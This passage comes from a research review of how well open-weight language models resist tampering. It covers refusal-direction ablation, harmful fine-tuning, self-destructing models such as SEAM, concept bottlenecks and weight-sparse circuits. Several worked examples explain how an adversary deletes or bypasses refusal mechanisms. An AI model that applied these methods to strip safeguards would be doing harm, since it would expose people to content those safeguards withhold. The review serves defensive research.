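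Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same ingredients but varied when they added them to the data. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. Without the search, models were safest immediately after pretraining if they got the ingredients 20% or 60% of the way through. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models were safest if they got them at the beginning or at 20%. So it may help to add the ingredients early, but not necessarily from the first token.

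Starting earlier also made it easier for a linear probe to separate safe text from harmful text. This might help developers monitor the model, but it is not evidence that the model resists tampering, because an attacker who estimates a refusal direction also looks for differences between harmful and harmless inputs.

### One direction, ten models

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether safety pretraining protects against ablation. They used six of the models that Maini and colleagues had released, each trained on a different mix of ingredients, and four widely used open models. They ablated one direction in each model and compared the model's answers to 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after. ChatGPT-5 labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and on a small sample its labels agreed closely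 with those of two human annotators.

Of the six models, the one trained on the full recipe (safe text, rewritten text, refusal dialogues and harm tags) lost the fewest refusals after ablation. Combining rewritten text with either tags or refusal dialogues also reduced the loss. The model trained on only safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests before ablation but answered many of them afterwards. The models trained on unaltered text or on safe text alone also lost refusals.

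Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several ingredients spreads the safety signal across the model, so that removing one direction removes less of it. They also describe training on refusals alone as the most fragile approach, but none of the six models was trained that way, because the refusal dialogues were always combined with safe and rewritten text.

The sample was small. A model that refuses 40 of 50 requests could plausibly have a true refusal rate from 67% to 89%, and the study reports no error bars. It tested only one model for each recipe. The names of the released files suggest that the full-recipe model went through a later version of chat training than the others, which could explain part of its advantage. All six models have 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

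A more serious problem is that Qwen3-14B lost no refusals under the ablation that Agnihotri and colleagues used. Other researchers have weakened refusals in this family without much trouble. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the search used to test *Bait-and-Recover* edited undefended Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. The ablation may therefore have missed the relevant direction in Qwen3.

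Agnihotri and colleagues' description of their method suggests how this could happen. Standard ablation, which Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to resist, deletes the difference between the groups' average activations. Agnihotri and colleagues instead describe subtracting each group's average from its activations, pooling the results and deleting the direction along which they vary most. This subtraction removes the difference between the averages before the method looks for a direction to delete.

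Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (5, 1) and (5, 7), and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (1, 6). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 4), so the difference in means is (4, 0). Subtracting each group's average leaves (0, −3) and (0, 3) for the harmful requests and (0, −2) and (0, 2) for the harmless ones. These vary only in the second number. Deleting the direction of the second number from the original activations leaves the first number at 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, so that number still separates the two groups.

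Real activations are rarely this tidy, and the ablation did weaken refusals in several models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The code may also differ from the description. But if the description is accurate, the full-recipe model could have kept its refusals either because its safety signal was spread out or because the method deleted the wrong direction. Repeating the test with the difference in means would help distinguish these explanations.

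### Safety pretraining and hostile training

Fine-tuning on mathematics tests for accidental damage. O'Brien and colleagues ran a harsher test, fine-tuning two of Maini and colleagues' models on 3,900 harmful examples for about 1,200 steps. Filtering made little difference to the effect of this fine-tuning. The filtered model was also considerably more vulnerable than the baseline to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

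The test left out the full recipe, so it provides little evidence about rewritten text, refusal dialogues or tags. None of these studies fine-tuned the full-recipe model on harmful examples. There is therefore good evidence that safety pretraining protects small models against accidental erosion, weak evidence that it protects against ablation, and almost no evidence that it protects against an adversary who trains on harmful data.

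*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the evidence that data filtering slows relearning. The researchers rescaled some weights of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its outputs. After 293 steps of training on biology questions, the rescaled model answered 69.3% of those questions correctly, against 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions, it scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered model. The run was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The result shows that the speed of relearning depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on what the model knows, but it does not show that the filtered model already had the knowledge.

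### Making harmful training ruin the model

If developers cannot stop harmful fine-tuning, they can try to make it useless to the person who does it. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to train a model that gives an adversary no advantage over starting from nothing. They measured the advantage as

$$\text{advantage} = \max_f M\big(f(\text{released model})\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\text{untrained model})\big)$$

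where $f$ is a way of fine-tuning and $M$ is the resulting score on the harmful task. The aim is an advantage of zero or less. To get there, they trained the model against simulated harmful fine-tuning, an idea that TAR later adapted to large language models, while keeping it good at a permitted task.

The experiment used a very small version of the language model BERT and a set of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model learned the forbidden task from ten examples. The simulated adversary could try 50 combinations of settings. The protected model learned to identify gender no better than an untrained one and remained good at identifying professions.

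Despite its name, this model lost only its head start on one task, which the developers had to choose in advance and collect data for. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with a method called SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability.

SEAM compares two gradients. One, $g_h$, shows how the weights affect the loss on harmful answers, and the other, $g_o$, shows how they affect the loss on ordinary answers. Training pushes the two in opposite directions by minimising their cosine similarity:

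$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos(g_h, g_o)$$

The first term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an adversary needs more training steps. The second term keeps the model refusing harmful requests. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful and ordinary losses are $g_h$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $g_o$ = (−0.6, −0.8), which have a cosine similarity of −0.96. An adversary who takes a step of size 0.1 to lower the harmful loss changes the weights by (−0.08, −0.06). The harmful loss falls by about 0.1, but the ordinary loss rises by 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.096, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks by almost as much as it gets better at harmful ones.

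Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment on Llama-2 7B, they trained the defence on half the categories in a harmful dataset and attacked with the other half. The table gives a harmfulness score, followed by average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the mildest attack | After the most aggressive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
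| Undefended | 5.0% / 51.6% | 27.1% / 51.9% | 77.5% / 48.9% |
| SEAM | 3.8% / 50.9% | 11.7% / 49.7% | 0.0% / 26.6% |

An accuracy of 26.6% is close to guessing on some of these tests, so the model had become nearly useless for any purpose. Harmless fine-tuning did not cause this collapse. SEAM models learned ordinary tasks about as well as undefended models, and training on sensitive but harmless questions did not reduce their accuracy.

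The collapse does not explain all of SEAM's protection. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest ordinary, the harmfulness score was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it. The SEAM model's accuracy barely changed, so the model resisted the training instead of breaking down.

Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent for open weights. A collapsed model is hard to restore, but an adversary can keep a copy of the original file and try again with different settings. The defence therefore works only if no settings make the model harmful while keeping it useful. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks designed with the defence in mind, but left for future work others that preserve the model's abilities.

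Outside tests suggest that such settings often exist. TamperBench, which counts only tampering that leaves general ability largely intact, tested SDD, a related method meant to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning. SDD was among the defences that barely changed the average harm score on two models. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different defence, cites evidence that fine-tuning adapted to preserve ability defeats tamper-resistance methods in general.

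Ablation doesn't trigger SEAM's trap because it involves no training on harmful answers. When Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B, ablation raised the share of harmful requests answered from at most 2% to between 73% and 96% on three test sets. A request counted as answered if any of 96 ablated versions of the model answered it.

SEAM makes a model lose ability when it is trained on harmful data, but it does not make the model's abilities depend on the refusal direction. To make a model resist ablation in the same way, a developer would have to create that dependence, so that deleting the direction damaged useful abilities as well. If refusal and useful abilities overlapped only partly, an adversary could remove just the parts of refusal that do not overlap, as Wei and colleagues did in Llama-2. If they overlapped fully, the developer could no longer reduce unwanted refusals without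 making the model worse at everything else.

### Concept bottlenecks

Readable architectures have almost the opposite aim, because they keep different functions apart so that people can inspect each one. In a concept bottleneck model, the computation has to pass through a short list of named concepts. One part of the model turns the input $x$ into a score for each concept, and another part produces the output $y$ from those scores alone:

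$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

A model that grades disease severity from X-rays might first score "bone spur" and "narrowed joint" and then compute the grade from those two scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it, which changes the grade.

Suppose a language model had a concept bottleneck and refused whenever its score for "danger" was above 0.5. A request scores 0.9 for danger, 0.8 for chemistry and 0.7 for a beginner's question. If someone fixes the danger score at 0, the model no longer refuses, and it still uses the other two scores to write about chemistry for a beginner.

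By design, a perfect concept bottleneck meets nearly all the conditions for removing a located part. The label gives the part's location, the bottleneck prevents other parts from taking over its role, and danger and chemistry are separate concepts, so one can be removed without the other. If the weights are open, an adversary can also make the edit.

A bottleneck's short list of concepts cannot hold everything a language model needs to write fluent text, so a practical design may add an unlabelled channel. Refusal could then depend partly on information in that channel, which would make deleting the "danger" score less effective at preventing refusals and make the score a less reliable explanation of them.

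### Weight-sparse transformers

Weight-sparse transformers are trained without labels. During training, the developer forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, for example by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every step. In an ordinary model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each MLP neuron takes all of them as input, while in a weight-sparse model it might take five. Researchers can then trace a behaviour through a small circuit of neurons and connections, instead of approximating it with directions or sparse autoencoders. However, a weight-sparse model needs much more computation to reach the same ability as an ordinary one.

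An adversary would still have to find the refusal circuit, but this should be easier in a sparse model than in an ordinary one. Sparse training could already have separated some of the refusal weights from the rest, and deleting a neuron should have fewer side effects when only a few others take input from it. However, a sparse model may have more than one refusal circuit. It would then still refuse after an adversary deleted the first, although the others would also be easier to trace.

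This argument is mostly theoretical. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how easily adversaries can remove refusals from a readable model and from an equally capable ordinary one. The nearest evidence is about steering. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) argues that if builders can easily steer an open-weight model towards safe behaviour, malicious users can steer it away by similar means. The trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues found between spreading refusal out and keeping it easy to correct suggests the same.

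### Detecting and repairing tampering

Defenders of readable structure can reply that it also exposes tampering. In the bottleneck example, an inspector could send the model a dangerous request and read the "danger" score. If the score is 0, or if it is 0.9 and the model answers anyway, the model has changed, and the inspector knows where to look. Restoring one labelled part should also take less work than repeating the safety training.

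Readable structure helps when a model has changed for legitimate reasons. If a model is supposed to be identical to the original, comparing the two files is enough to reveal any change. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents alters many weights, so comparing the files only confirms that the model is different. A readable part could show whether the fine-tuning had also weakened the model's refusals, and the company could then repair them.

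But detection and repair help only people who want the safeguard to work. An adversary who runs a private copy will not have it inspected or restore what they deleted. The reply is convincing for accidental damage, and for users who download a model that someone else has modified, but not for deliberate misuse. To limit misuse, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* mentions distributing models in a form that people can run on their own computers but cannot practically edit. That protection would come from restricting access to the weights, so it would work equally well whether or not the model was readable.

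A safety measure can be easy to interpret or hard to remove without being both. Refusal in ordinary chat models is hard to interpret but easy to remove. Data filtering can come closer to being easy to interpret and hard to undo. A developer can publish the exact list of filter terms so that anyone can see what the model was not taught, and an adversary who reads the list still has to find suitable text and train the model on it.
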